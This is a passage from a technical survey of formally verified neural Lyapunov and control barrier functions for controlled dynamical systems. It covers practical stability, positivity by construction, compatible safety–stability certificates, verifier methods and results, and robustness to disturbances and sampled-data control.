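Here V̇ = 2x²(0.0001 − x²), which is negative whenever |x| > 0.01. A verifier that leaves out |x| ≤ 0.01 correctly accepts V, yet every trajectory that starts away from zero settles at 0.01 or −0.01. Ledesma Martin and Pauli say that excluding a ball can give practical stability, meaning that the state comes close to the origin and stays close, but not convergence to the origin.

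A state that stays "close" to the origin may still be much farther from it than the radius of the ball. With V = x₁² + 100x₂² and a ball of radius 0.01, the smallest sublevel set that contains the ball is V ≤ 0.01. This set extends to x₁ = 0.1, ten times the ball's radius, and the state can move around within it even if V decreases everywhere outside the ball. In discrete time, the verifier must also check where a state in the ball can jump.

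Practical stability is probably enough for a machine whose sensors err by more than the size of this set. But a paper that proves only practical stability should give the size of the set and not claim asymptotic stability.

### Using the linearised system near the origin

A separate proof can cover the neighbourhood of the origin where the solver fails. A smooth closed-loop system is almost linear there, and for a stable linear system one can compute a quadratic Lyapunov function. The proof must then show that the nonlinear part is too small to stop this function from decreasing along trajectories.

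Take the pendulum from the first section and write ω for its angular speed. The controller u = −5.23θ − 0.567ω gives

θ̈ = −θ − 2ω + e(θ), where e(θ) = 14.7(sin θ − θ).

For the linear part, the function V = 1.5θ² + θω + 0.5ω² has derivative −(θ² + ω²). With the nonlinear part included,

V̇ = −(θ² + ω²) + (θ + ω)e(θ).

Asking dReal to show that the second term is smaller than the first fails, because both are zero at the origin. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) avoids this with the mean value theorem, and *LyZNet* (2024) provides the method as a software tool. The solver bounds the derivative of e instead of e itself. This derivative is 14.7(cos θ − 1), which is zero at the origin and at most 0.66 in size for |θ| ≤ 0.3. Hence |e(θ)| ≤ 0.66|θ|. Since |(θ + ω)θ| is never more than 1.21(θ² + ω²), it follows that

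V̇ ≤ −0.2(θ² + ω²).

The solver now has slack at the origin, because the derivative is zero there and the solver only has to show that it stays below about 0.83. The argument requires a set that contains the straight line from each of its states to the origin. The sublevel set V ≤ 0.09 meets this requirement, and it stays within |θ| ≤ 0.3 because V is never less than θ².

Liu points out that when inputs are limited, the linear controller must also respect those limits on the inner set. The torque on this set never exceeds 1.9, well below the limit of 12.

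Liu and colleagues use such an inner set to complete the proof for a neural V. They use bisection to find a level c₁ for which the set V ≤ c₁ lies within the inner set, and then the largest c₂ for which dReal can prove that V decreases wherever c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂. A trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ therefore enters the inner set, where the quadratic function guarantees that it converges to the origin itself. However, the certificate consists of two functions, and the controller switches from one to the other.

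*Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) builds a quadratic term into the neural V and chooses its matrix to guarantee descent near the origin, so a single function works both near the origin and away from it. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions of Lyapunov and Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman* (2026) trains V to solve a differential equation and bounds the second derivatives of the error near the origin, which ensures that the error is smaller than a quadratic lower bound on the rate at which V should fall.

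Linearisation does not help with a system such as ẋ = −x³, whose linear part is zero. V = x² is still a Lyapunov function, since V̇ = −2x⁴. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) handles such cases by using the lowest-degree part of the dynamics, here the cubic term, in place of the linear part. A bound shows that the other terms are small within some radius, and a solver checks the shell outside that radius.

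### Building positivity into the network

The condition V > 0 has the same problem as the descent condition, because V is zero at the origin. But V depends only on the network, so the designer can choose an architecture that makes V positive everywhere else for any weights.

Subtracting a constant, as in V(x) = φ(x) − φ(0), makes V zero at the origin but may leave it negative elsewhere. Yang and colleagues use

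V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)x‖₁,

where φ is an ordinary network, R is a trained matrix, ε is a small positive number and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The matrix εI + RᵀR is always invertible, so the second term is positive at every nonzero state. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use a simpler version, ReLU(φ(x) − φ(0)) + ε‖x‖₁, and two architectures that also control the shape of V.

Their input convex network restricts the weights between hidden layers to be nonnegative, which makes V convex. Every sublevel set is then convex too, so V cannot dip again beyond the band. In their Polyak-Łojasiewicz network, V is ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where G is a network that multiplies distances by at least μ and at most ν. With μ = 0.5 and ν = 2,

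0.125‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ 2‖x‖².

These bounds prove positivity but also restrict the shape of the certified region. The farthest point of any level surface is at most four times as far from the origin as the nearest, so this V cannot closely fit a long, thin region of attraction.

The absolute values and ReLUs in these formulas create kinks, which are harmless in discrete time but in continuous time bring back the problems with gradients at hinges.

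Positivity by construction can also help to prove descent near the origin. If V is known to be positive, the non-strict inequality V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) is enough, because it forces V to fall at every nonzero state and allows equality at zero. Take x⁺ = 0.9x, V = |x| and κ = 0.05. The quantity that must not be positive is

0.9|x| − 0.95|x| = −0.05|x|.

On the box [0, 0.1] both absolute values are straight lines, so linear bounds are exact and their maximum is 0. The box passes even though it contains the origin. The box [−0.1, 0.1] fails because the best straight line above 0.9|x| is the constant 0.09. The verifier therefore has to split exactly at the origin, and Yang and colleagues changed their splitting rule to favour splits there.

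This does not work for every V. With V = x², the quantity is 0.81x² − 0.95x². If the verifier bounds the two terms separately by straight lines, the upper line for the first term is too high for the check to pass on a box [0, h], however small h is. A quadratic V needs an argument like the one for the pendulum.

A structured V still needs a proof of descent. For all their architectures, Ledesma Martin and Pauli check descent only outside a small ball around the origin. Their proposition on the region of attraction assumes descent at every nonzero state, so this check can prove at most practical stability for the regions they compute.

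### When safety and descent conflict

A system can have a valid barrier function and a valid Lyapunov function and still have no control that satisfies both conditions. Consider a robot in the plane with ẋ = u, a goal at the origin and a circular obstacle of radius 1 centred at (2, 0). Use

b = (x₁ − 2)² + x₂² − 1 and V = x₁² + x₂².

At (3, 0), on the far side of the obstacle, b = 0 and its gradient is (2, 0), so safety requires 2u₁ ≥ 0. The gradient of V is (6, 0), so descent requires 6u₁ < 0. No control satisfies both, however strong the motor is and whichever α is chosen.

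When V must decrease at a minimum rate, the conflict extends beyond a single point. If safety requires ḃ ≥ −b and stability requires V̇ ≤ −0.1V, no control satisfies both conditions at any point on the axis between x₁ = 3 and about 3.17. If stability instead requires V̇ ≤ −V, the conflict covers the whole axis behind the obstacle.

Changing V can move the conflict but cannot remove it. If a Lipschitz controller brought every state outside the obstacle safely to the goal, then a loop of starting states around the obstacle would eventually lie entirely in a small disc around the goal and no longer encircle the obstacle. But a loop cannot stop encircling the obstacle without crossing it, so no such controller can exist, and the certified region must leave out some safe states.

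If a safety filter relaxes the descent constraint here, a robot that starts at (4, 0) and heads straight for the goal comes to rest at (3, 0).

### Verifying a compatible pair

*Verification and Synthesis of Compatible Control Lyapunov and Control Barrier Functions* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines b and V as compatible if, at every state with b ≥ 0 and V ≤ 1, some permitted control satisfies both inequalities. At a fixed state, both inequalities are linear in u, so Farkas's lemma applies, as it did at the hinges of ReLU networks. At (3, 0), adding three times the safety requirement −2u₁ ≤ 0 to the descent requirement 6u₁ < 0 gives 0 < 0, so no control satisfies both.

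They search for polynomial b and V together and use sum-of-squares optimisation to prove that no state has such a contradiction. On a two-state example with |u| ≤ 1, functions they built separately were incompatible in part of the region that both were meant to cover, while functions they built together were compatible throughout. The method also worked for a 13-state quadrotor that must stay above the ground, where each check took 213 seconds. The underlying condition is exact, but the practical version limits the degrees of the polynomials, so it may reject a compatible pair.

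Liu requires V to fall at every nonzero certified state, but requires a single control to satisfy both conditions only on the boundary, where it must make V fall and b rise. This is enough to merge the two functions into one. The construction comes from *Computing Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025), and Liu extends it to limited inputs. With signs changed to match b ≥ 0 for safe states, the merged function is

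W = (1 − s)V + s(1 − b),

where s grows smoothly from 0 in the interior to 1 on the boundary. If V is first scaled down so that V ≤ 1 − b wherever s is changing, the gradient of W is a combination of ∇V and −∇b with nonnegative weights. A control that lowers V and raises b therefore lowers W. The set W ≤ 1 is exactly the certified set, so W proves both safety and convergence.

Liu used dReal to verify pairs for the same two-state example and for a power converter with three states and two inputs. Checking the barrier condition alone took less than 0.1 seconds in each case, but checking compatibility took 166 and 75 seconds, partly because Farkas's lemma adds unknowns, four even with a single input. In both examples, the certified region was larger than the one from sum-of-squares methods.

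Dai and colleagues use polynomials, and Liu combines a quadratic V with a smooth approximation to the given safety constraints, so none of these pairs is neural. Liu's theorem needs only continuously differentiable functions, so two tanh networks could be merged in the same way, but dReal would have to handle both networks and the extra unknowns in a single formula. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Lyapunov-Barrier Functions with a Zubov PDE Formulation* (2025) avoids the compatibility check by learning a single function for both purposes and verifying its derivative condition directly.

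## Methods and results for verified neural Lyapunov functions

A control Lyapunov function V requires only that, at each state, some permitted control makes V decrease. Most verifiers prove the more specific claim that V decreases under one particular controller, usually a network trained alongside V.

A check that V decreases under a particular controller can fail even when V is a valid control Lyapunov function. For example, V = x² is a valid control Lyapunov function on |x| < 1 for ẋ = x + u with |u| ≤ 1. Under the controller u = −0.5x, the closed loop is ẋ = 0.5x, so V increases and the check fails. Under u = −2x, clipped to [−1, 1], the check succeeds for every |x| < 1.

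Verifying V with one controller also proves that a suitable control exists, because the controller's output is one. If the check fails, V may still work with a different controller. A poorly matched controller can also make the certified region smaller than it would be with a better one. Among the methods in this section, only that of Liu and colleagues directly tests whether a suitable control exists, as the definition of a control Lyapunov function requires, while the others verify a fixed controller.

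### SMT solvers and linear controllers

In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) train a tanh network V and a controller together. Their loss adds V(0)² to the average of max(0, −V) + max(0, V̇) over sampled states. The controller starts as a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the optimal linear controller for the linearised system, and in practice it nearly always stays linear.

The SMT solver dReal then searches for a state outside a small ball around the origin where V ≤ 0 or V̇ ≥ 0. Any such state goes into the training data. The search is necessary even when the loss is zero, because the useless function V = 0 also has zero loss. If dReal finds no such state, V decreases along trajectories everywhere outside the ball, which gives practical stability.

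To enlarge the certified region, Chang and colleagues add the average of ‖x‖ − αV(x) to the loss, intending it to control how fast V grows with distance from the origin. But ‖x‖ does not depend on the trained parameters, so the term as printed only pushes V up everywhere.

They report larger certified regions than LQR and sum-of-squares methods on a pendulum, a path-following vehicle, a landing drone and multi-link balancing robots. The results for two-state systems deserve the most weight, since Yang and colleagues mention errors and reproducibility problems in the results for systems with more than two states. For the pendulum, the verified domain was a disc of radius 6 in angle and angular speed, so the certified region has an area of at most 113. The torque limit was generous, at 8.15 times mgl, the largest torque gravity can exert.

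*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, Quartz and colleagues, 2022) extends this approach to systems whose equations are unknown. One network learns the dynamics from samples, and a second provides the Lyapunov function V and a nonlinear controller. Lipschitz constants bound the error of the learned dynamics between samples. If V decreases fast enough under the learned dynamics to outweigh that error, the real system is also stable. The paper treats only two-dimensional systems, and its pendulum domain is a disc of radius 4.

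### Proving that a control exists

Liu and colleagues start from an optimal control problem. Let q(x) + uᵀRu be a running cost that is positive away from the origin, and let V(x) be the lowest total cost of steering the state from x to the origin. Then V satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation

min over u of [∇V·(f + gu) + q + uᵀRu] = 0.

Under the minimising control, V̇ = −q − uᵀRu, which is negative at every nonzero state. An exact smooth solution would therefore be a control Lyapunov function on the set of all states that some control can drive to the origin.

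V is awkward to learn because it grows without limit near the edge of that set. The uncontrolled system ẋ = −x + x³ with q = x² shows how to avoid this. Its cost is V = −½ ln(1 − x²), which becomes infinite at |x| = 1. But

W = 1 − e^(−2V) = x²

is finite there, and setting W = 1 for |x| ≥ 1 makes W < 1 exactly on the region of attraction. Liu and colleagues train a network to approximate W = tanh(0.1V) instead, which has the same effect.

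The training loss includes the squared error in the transformed equation at random states, so W need not be known at most of them. The loss also uses some data points computed with Pontryagin's maximum principle, a set of differential equations that an optimal trajectory must satisfy. For each starting state, a numerical solver searches for a trajectory that satisfies these equations and ends near the origin. The trajectory's total cost gives V at the starting state.

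Liu and colleagues assume unlimited controls. As with barrier functions, the verifier then only has to check the states where the control has no effect, and prove that

L_g V(x) = 0 implies L_f V(x) < 0 at every nonzero x.

### Why quadratic functions do surprisingly well

Liu and colleagues tried quadratic functions from the LQR equations before networks. The SMT solver Z3 proved in about 20 milliseconds that a quadratic function is a control Lyapunov function on the entire state space for a controlled Van der Pol oscillator and a four-state chain of masses and springs. The proof for a 12-state chain took less than a second. Other researchers had trained a network with 1,545 parameters as a local control Lyapunov function for a pendulum. A quadratic function worked globally for the pendulum, and the proof took 10 milliseconds.

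The pendulum result is less surprising once one writes out the condition. Take V = 1.5θ² + θω + 0.5ω² from the previous section, where ω is the angular speed. The torque has no effect on V only where ∂V/∂ω = θ + ω = 0, which is the line ω = −θ. On this line,

V̇ = (3θ + ω)ω = −2θ².

Gravity and friction affect only ω̇, whose coefficient is zero here, so they drop out of the condition. With unlimited torque, the check therefore covers a single line and does not depend on the strength of gravity.

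The quadratic result is of little use for pendulums with weak motors. Suppose the motor can exert a torque of at most mgl/3. Gravity is then stronger than the motor whenever the pendulum is at rest more than 19.5 degrees from both upright and hanging straight down. At all those states, V rises under every permitted torque. Liu and colleagues leave input limits to future work.

A neural function did help on a system that has no global quadratic control Lyapunov function:

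ẋ₁ = −x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁ + (1 + u)(x₁² − 1)x₂.

Here the control has no effect when x₂ = 0 or |x₁| = 1. A verified quadratic function certified a region about as large as that of an earlier rational function and larger than that of a sixth-degree sum-of-squares function. In the plots, a tanh network with two layers of 30 neurons certified a much larger region than the quadratic function did. Liu and colleagues don't report the area of the network's region or how long dReal took to verify the network.

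Of 3,000 attempts to compute optimal trajectories from starting states with coordinates between −4 and 4, 1,254 succeeded (a figure caption gives 1,524). Adding the equation to the loss also let the network learn a useful W on a domain extending to ±18, farther than a network trained on the data alone could extrapolate.

This example also shows how much the verified region shrinks when the controller is fixed. Liu and colleagues proved that a suitable control exists for W ≤ 0.8334. For one controller derived from the same network, they could verify W ≤ 0.8317. Converted back to V, the two limits differ by about 0.5 per cent. The difference is small because the controller comes from the same near-optimal function. A separately designed controller could shrink the region much more.

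### Mixed-integer programming for ReLU networks

Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, represent the controller, the Lyapunov function V and the discrete-time dynamics with leaky ReLU networks, whose activations may keep a small positive slope for negative inputs. With these networks, the change in V over one step is piecewise linear, so a mixed-integer program can find its exact maximum.

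The program gives each undecided neuron a binary variable β. For an ordinary ReLU with input y between −1 and 2 and output w, the constraints are

w ≥ 0, w ≥ y, w ≤ 2β, w ≤ y + 1 − β.

The constraints force w = y when β = 1 and w = 0 when β = 0, so the program describes the network exactly. However, k undecided neurons allow up to 2ᵏ settings of the binary variables. The solver avoids trying most of them by discarding groups of settings that cannot contain the maximum.

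The Lyapunov function has the form V(x) = φ(x) − φ(0) + ‖Rx‖₁, where φ is a network and R is a trained matrix of full rank. The network part can be negative, so two optimisation programs are needed, one to check that V is positive away from the origin and the other to check that V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x). Each program maximises the violation of its condition. The violation is zero at the origin, so the maximum is at least zero, and the condition is proved if the maximum is exactly zero. The proof does not have to exclude a ball around the origin, apart from the solver's numerical tolerance.

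If the maximum is positive, the solver returns the worst violation and often other counterexamples. Dai and colleagues either add these to the training data or adjust the networks directly to reduce the worst violation. They clip the controller's output to the input limits, and mixed-integer constraints can also describe this clipping exactly. The method cannot handle systems such as a unicycle, which no sufficiently regular feedback controller can stabilise.

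They applied it to a pendulum, a planar quadrotor and a 3D quadrotor, and reported better performance than an LQR controller. A full quadrotor model normally has 12 states, more than any other system with a neural Lyapunov function in this section. However, the proof is for a neural network trained to approximate the quadrotor's dynamics, so it does not cover the approximation error.

Wu, Clark and colleagues removed that restriction in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023). They divide the domain into cells and enclose the real dynamics between two affine functions in each cell. The mixed-integer program must then prove that the Lyapunov function decreases for every next state between those functions. Their verifier took 7.8 seconds for a pendulum, 13.3 seconds for a vehicle following a path and 448 seconds for a four-state cart-pole (a pole balanced on a moving cart).

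Wu and colleagues' result for a six-state aircraft was wrong because a coding error, which Yang and colleagues discovered, gave a sound solver the wrong region to check. The region was meant to contain every state whose largest coordinate in absolute value was between 0.1 and 1, leaving out only a small cube around the origin that makes up a millionth of the box. The code used the smallest coordinate instead, so it skipped every state with any coordinate below 0.1 in absolute value, which is 47 per cent of the box. After Wu and colleagues corrected the error, training on the aircraft no longer succeeded.

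### Bound propagation inside a sublevel set

Yang and colleagues replaced the mixed-integer solver with alpha-beta-CROWN, the general bound-propagation tool. They require V to fall only at states where V < ρ, and the certified region can extend to the edges of the verified box.

The search for the largest valid ρ starts from an estimate produced during training. If verification succeeds, the search multiplies ρ by a fixed factor until verification fails. If verification fails at the start, the search divides ρ until verification succeeds. Bisection then narrows the gap between the passing and failing values.

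This verifier took 129 seconds instead of 448 on the cart-pole network that Wu and colleagues had already trained. It took slightly longer than before on their pendulum network because starting the tool used most of the time. It also certified larger regions for the pendulum and the path-following vehicle without retraining, which shows that the earlier condition had excluded part of the region that could be certified with those networks.

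The new condition mattered even more in training. For a six-state planar quadrotor, Yang and colleagues also trained with the older condition, which requires V to fall throughout the box. A simple gradient search kept finding counterexamples, so verification could not succeed. Training with the new condition eliminated the counterexamples, and the team verified a controller with two layers of eight neurons.

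They use the same gradient search to supply training data and run the verifier only at the end. For the quadrotor, training took 8.1 minutes and verification took 1.1 hours.

### Controllers that see only sensor readings

The proofs so far assume that the controller receives the full state. Yang and colleagues also verified output-feedback controllers, which receive only sensor readings. A second network, called an observer, helps estimate the state. At each step, the observer predicts the next state from its current estimate and corrects the prediction using the difference between the actual and expected sensor readings.

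The verifier must now account for both the true state x and the estimation error e, so it treats the pair (x, e) as a single state with twice as many dimensions and proves that V(x, e) decreases. This combined state has four dimensions for a pendulum with a sensor for its angle but not its speed, and eight for a simplified quadrotor that measures its height and tilt with a lidar.

Each point in the certified region pairs a true state with an initial estimation error. A starting state that is certified with a good initial estimate may therefore fall outside the region with a poor one.

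The eight-dimensional proof took 8.9 hours. Yang and colleagues call the certified region "decently large", but Shi, Li and colleagues later measured its volume as 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024). That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the verified box's volume.

The region is wider than that fraction suggests, because volumes shrink quickly in eight dimensions. An ellipsoid that touches every side of the box fills only 1.6 per cent of it. The certified region has the same volume as an ellipsoid that reaches 38 per cent of the way to each side, which is about 4 centimetres above and below the target height.

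### Training on the bounds themselves

A network can satisfy the decrease condition with room to spare and still be hard to verify. Suppose the margin on −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 is

0.1 + 5 ReLU(x) − 5 ReLU(x),

with the last two terms coming from separate neurons. The margin is 0.1 everywhere, so no counterexample exists. But CROWN bounds the two neurons separately, using a lower line for one and an upper line for the other. Its best lower bound is −2.4, and the verifier has to split the interval. More training on individual states would not change the network, because it has no violations.

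Shi and colleagues therefore put the certified bound into the loss. They divide the domain into boxes, compute an upper bound on the violation in each one, and penalise every box where this bound is above zero. The bounds are differentiable, so gradient descent can reduce them. In the small example, gradient descent would shrink the two cancelling weights.

After each training epoch, the program splits every box it could not verify. It tries a cut along each dimension and keeps the one with the lowest loss. This concentrates small boxes where the condition is hard to prove. For the planar quadrotor, the training set grew from 46,336 boxes to 29 million.

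Another loss term encourages a chosen share of random states to satisfy V < ρ, because training could otherwise shrink the certified region to almost nothing.

Training ends with up to 6 per cent of the boxes unproved. The final verifier starts from the boxes that training created and splits them further. For the eight-dimensional quadrotor, it examined 2.7 billion boxes in 0.8 hours. When it started from the whole domain instead, it had not finished after 12 hours.

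The table compares the two methods' results. Times cover final verification only. Region sizes are given as shares of the box that Shi and colleagues list, calculated from their measured areas and volumes. The vehicle's weight is mg.

| System | Dimensions | Input limit | Yang and colleagues, time | Region | Shi and colleagues, time | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.15 mgl | 33 s | 41.5% | 1.8 s | 87.7% |
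| Pendulum | 2 | 1.02 mgl | 25 s | 32.5% | 2.2 s | 79.5% |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | unclear | 94 s | 26.8% | 5.3 s | 52.3% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.25 mg per rotor | 1.1 h | 0.06% | 49 s | 1.0% |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 1.5 mg per rotor | 8.9 h | 0.0007% | 0.8 h | 0.11% |

The certified volume grew by a factor of 16 for the planar quadrotor and 164 for the quadrotor with lidar, equivalent to average increases of about 60 and 90 per cent in each direction.

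The savings in total time are less impressive. Training and verification together took 1.51 hours for the planar quadrotor, compared with 1.24 hours for the method of Yang and colleagues. With lidar, the total fell from 9 hours to 2.8.

Shi and colleagues also verified the cart-pole in 2.7 seconds and the six-state aircraft in 16 seconds. Their certified region for the cart-pole had a volume of 1.35, compared with 0.037 for the network of Wu and colleagues. The verification times that Shi and colleagues list for Wu and colleagues are those of Yang and colleagues' verifier on the same networks. The original mixed-integer verifier took more than three times as long on the cart-pole.

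The torque limit for the four-dimensional pendulum is unclear. Shi and colleagues list it as mgl/3, but Yang and colleagues used that limit with a box of volume 2.5, which is too small to hold the region of volume 6.26 listed for Yang's network. Yang and colleagues used a larger box with a limit of 1.36 mgl, so the comparison probably uses this higher limit, which makes the problem easier.

For every system in the table with more than two dimensions, V is quadratic and only the controller (and observer, if there is one) is a neural network. The networks used for V in two dimensions had hidden layers of 16, 16 and 8 neurons. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues also show a region certified by a neural V for the four-dimensional pendulum.

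As the previous section showed, a verifier that bounds V(x⁺) and V(x) separately can fail near the origin when V is quadratic. Neither paper explains how its verifier handled this on the quadrotors. If either verifier excluded a small neighbourhood of the origin, its results establish only practical stability.

### Structured networks compared with a quadratic

Ledesma Martin and Pauli use mixed-integer programming to prove the decrease condition for the structured networks of the previous section. They encode each ReLU exactly and use affine bounds for the dynamics, as Wu and colleagues did. Functions with squared outputs require a quadratic program, which is generally harder to solve.

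The method first trains the controller to imitate LQR, then trains V for that controller, and finally trains both together. After the original box passes verification, the method checks successive rings around it, without retraining, until one fails.

They compared several forms of the Lyapunov function V, each with about 320 to 340 parameters, using a controller with 177 parameters. The table gives each form's average certified area over five runs, counting failed runs as zero.

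| Form of V | Pendulum, original box | Pendulum, after expansion | Path following, original box | Path following, after expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyak-Łojasiewicz network | 132.3 | 820.7 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Quadratic | 60.5 | 323.8 | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| Input convex network with ‖x‖₁ term | 50.4 | 256.0 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary ReLU network | 40.1 | 193.9 | 9.8 | 16.0 |

More parameters don't guarantee a larger certificate. On the pendulum, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network more than doubled the quadratic's area, but the other networks did worse than the quadratic on average. For the path-following vehicle, the quadratic did best once the domain expanded.

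The certified area also depends on the limit placed on the ratio between the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network's largest and smallest stretching of distances. In a separate run, lowering this limit from 4 to 2 increased the certified area in the original pendulum box from 147 to 262. A lower limit makes the level sets rounder, which suits this problem.

The pendulum, torque limit and original box match those in the earlier experiments, so the areas are roughly comparable. Out of a possible 576, the certified area was 53 for Wu and colleagues' network, 239 for Yang and colleagues' and 505 for Shi and colleagues'. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's average of 132 is clearly larger than Wu and colleagues' mixed-integer result but well below the two results with bound propagation. Part of the gap comes from their requirement that the whole sublevel set fit inside the box.

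The expanded area of 821 is not directly comparable to 505 because it comes from a larger domain. Much of that domain also repeats the same physical positions. In the model, angles a full turn apart are different states, so θ = 12 and θ = −0.57 count separately even though the pendulum is in nearly the same position. But the larger domain also includes higher speeds, which are physically different states.

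Ledesma Martin and Pauli also cite a recent method by Li, Zhong and colleagues, whose certified regions they describe as less conservative than earlier ones. The method combines Zubov-based training, which is related to the transformed equation of Liu and colleagues, with bound propagation and gradual expansion of the domain.

None of these papers measures how a neural V compares with a quadratic one on the six- or eight-dimensional systems, where a larger region would be most valuable. Yang and colleagues say quadratics are often easier to train and interpret, while networks can represent more shapes. Training a quadratic V with the same controller and checking it with the same verifier would show how much of the certified region comes from the neural V.

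## What the proof assumes about the running system

A proof of the barrier condition applies to the equation ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. It covers a real machine only if the machine follows that equation, the controller has access to the true state and adjusts its output continuously, and the filter and the verifier both compute correctly. Every real machine violates these assumptions slightly. The usual remedy is to require extra margin in the barrier condition, so a certificate with no margin is of little practical use.

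For the system ẋ = x + u with |u| ≤ 1, the largest invariant set, |x| ≤ 1, has no margin at its boundary. Shrinking the set to |x| ≤ 0.9, with b = 0.81 − x² and α(b) = b, gives a margin of 0.18 at the new boundary.

### Disturbances and modelling errors

Let the true velocity be f(x) + g(x)u + w, where w stands for wind, unmodelled friction and other errors, and each entry wᵢ lies between −w̄ᵢ and w̄ᵢ. The disturbance adds ∇b·w to ḃ. In the worst case, every entry takes the limit that lowers b, and ḃ loses

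w̄₁|∂b/∂x₁| + … + w̄ₙ|∂b/∂xₙ|.

The robust condition requires the best achievable ḃ, minus this sum, to be at least −α(b). *Training Neural Network Controllers Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) uses a linear program to find the worst disturbance at each state. When the disturbance set is a box, the sum above is the program's solution. Interval verifiers already bound the gradient, so the extra term adds little computation.

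For b = 0.81 − x², the gradient has magnitude 1.8 at the boundary. A disturbance of up to 0.05 can therefore reduce the margin by up to 0.09, or half, and a disturbance of 0.1 can eliminate it. The set |x| ≤ 1 tolerates no disturbance.

On the pendulum, the motor can directly counter a disturbance to the angular acceleration. The motor can add up to 36|∂b/∂θ̇| to ḃ, and a disturbance of 3.6 radians per second squared can cancel a tenth of that. An engineer can therefore run an ordinary verifier with a torque limit of 10.8 instead of 12, and the proof will cover every disturbance up to 3.6. A 10 per cent error in the gravity term would account for up to 1.47 of the 3.6.

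The filter has to enforce the robust condition too. If it ignores a disturbance that can lower ḃ by δ, it guarantees only ḃ ≥ −γb − δ. The right side is zero at b = −δ/γ, so b can fall to that level but no further. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) proves a general result of this kind, in which a relaxed version of the set remains invariant. In the example, a disturbance of 0.02 lets the state reach |x| = 0.92 instead of 0.90. This bound is valid only because the barrier condition also holds slightly outside the certified set, which a proof that checks only the boundary does not establish.

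Always planning for the worst disturbance makes a filter conservative. In *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Uncertainty Estimation*, Das, Wei and Burdick (2023) instead estimate the disturbance while the machine runs and prove a bound on the estimation error, so the filter needs a margin only for that error. They demonstrate the method in simulations of adaptive cruise control and of a multirotor avoiding obstacles. But a good estimate can't enlarge the set in which the motor can keep the state. With a known disturbance of 0.1 pushing outward at x = 0.95, full opposing control still gives ẋ = 0.05, so x keeps growing.

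For discrete-time systems, the disturbance can simply become another input to the verifier. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* gives a condition for Lyapunov functions:

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w), with ψ(w) ≤ ν.

The verifier proves this for every state with V(x) ≤ ρ and every allowed disturbance, and also proves that the next state stays in the verified box. If ν/κ ≤ ρ, a state that starts where V(x) ≤ ρ never leaves that region. With κ = 0.1 and ν = 0.02, ρ must be at least 0.2. The proof then guarantees only that V eventually settles at or below about 0.2, ten times ν, rather than that the state converges to the origin. Each independent disturbance also adds a dimension to the region that the verifier must split.

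All these methods need a bound on the model error. The largest error in a flight log may be smaller than the largest possible error, so a bound from data also needs an argument about the states between the samples. The work of Zhou and colleagues on unknown systems uses Lipschitz constants to make this argument, and the proof then assumes that those constants are correct.

### Control that changes only at updates

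A digital controller computes an input, holds it for a period T, and then computes the next one. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) notes that the continuous-time condition assumes the input is computed and applied continuously. Wang and colleagues concede that their filter guarantees safety only "with infinite control frequency".

The failure is easy to produce. Take b = 1 − x² with α(b) = 10b and T = 0.1. At x = 0.9 the filter permits any control up to 0.156. If the machine holds that control for the whole period, the state reaches

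x = 1.056e^0.1 − 0.156 = 1.011,

from which no permitted control can bring it back. The filter satisfied its constraint at the moment of the update.

Wang and colleagues call the gap between continuous controllers and digital ones an open question, but Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, had already derived conditions that close it for smooth barrier functions. Their best condition uses the second derivative of b along the motion. Suppose b̈ ≥ −η while the controller holds its output, and γT ≤ 1. At each update the controller must choose a control with

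ḃ ≥ −γb + ½ηT.

At a time τ after the update, b is at least b_k + ḃ_kτ − ½ητ², where b_k and ḃ_k are the values at the update. Substituting the condition gives

b ≥ (1 − γτ)b_k + ½ητ(T − τ),

and neither term is negative for τ between 0 and T. (The paper treats negative values as safe, so the signs here are reversed.)

In the failed example, η is 12 and the extra margin is 0.6. The filter now limits the control at x = 0.9 to −0.178, and the state reaches only 0.976. But no permitted control exists there, because b = 1 − x² has too little slack near its boundary. With b = 0.81 − x² instead, η is 10.64 and the slack with γ = 1 is at least 0.18 throughout the set. A permitted control therefore always exists if the extra margin, 5.32T, is at most 0.18. About 30 updates a second are enough.

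Breeden and colleagues compared four such conditions on a unicycle avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft that must not point an instrument at the sun. The margin in the table is the extra ḃ the controller must achieve at T = 0.1. Shrinkage is how far the condition can keep the spacecraft from the boundary of its safe set, measured in b, for the most favourable α.

| Basis of the margin | Unicycle margin | Spacecraft margin | Shrinkage, T = 0.1 | Shrinkage, T = 0.01 |
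|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constants, exponential growth | 1.3 × 10⁵⁰ | 14.2 | 9.8 | 0.23 |
| Lipschitz constants, maximum speed | 570 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Largest change in the condition | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.082 |
| Second derivative of b | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.013 | 0.00013 |

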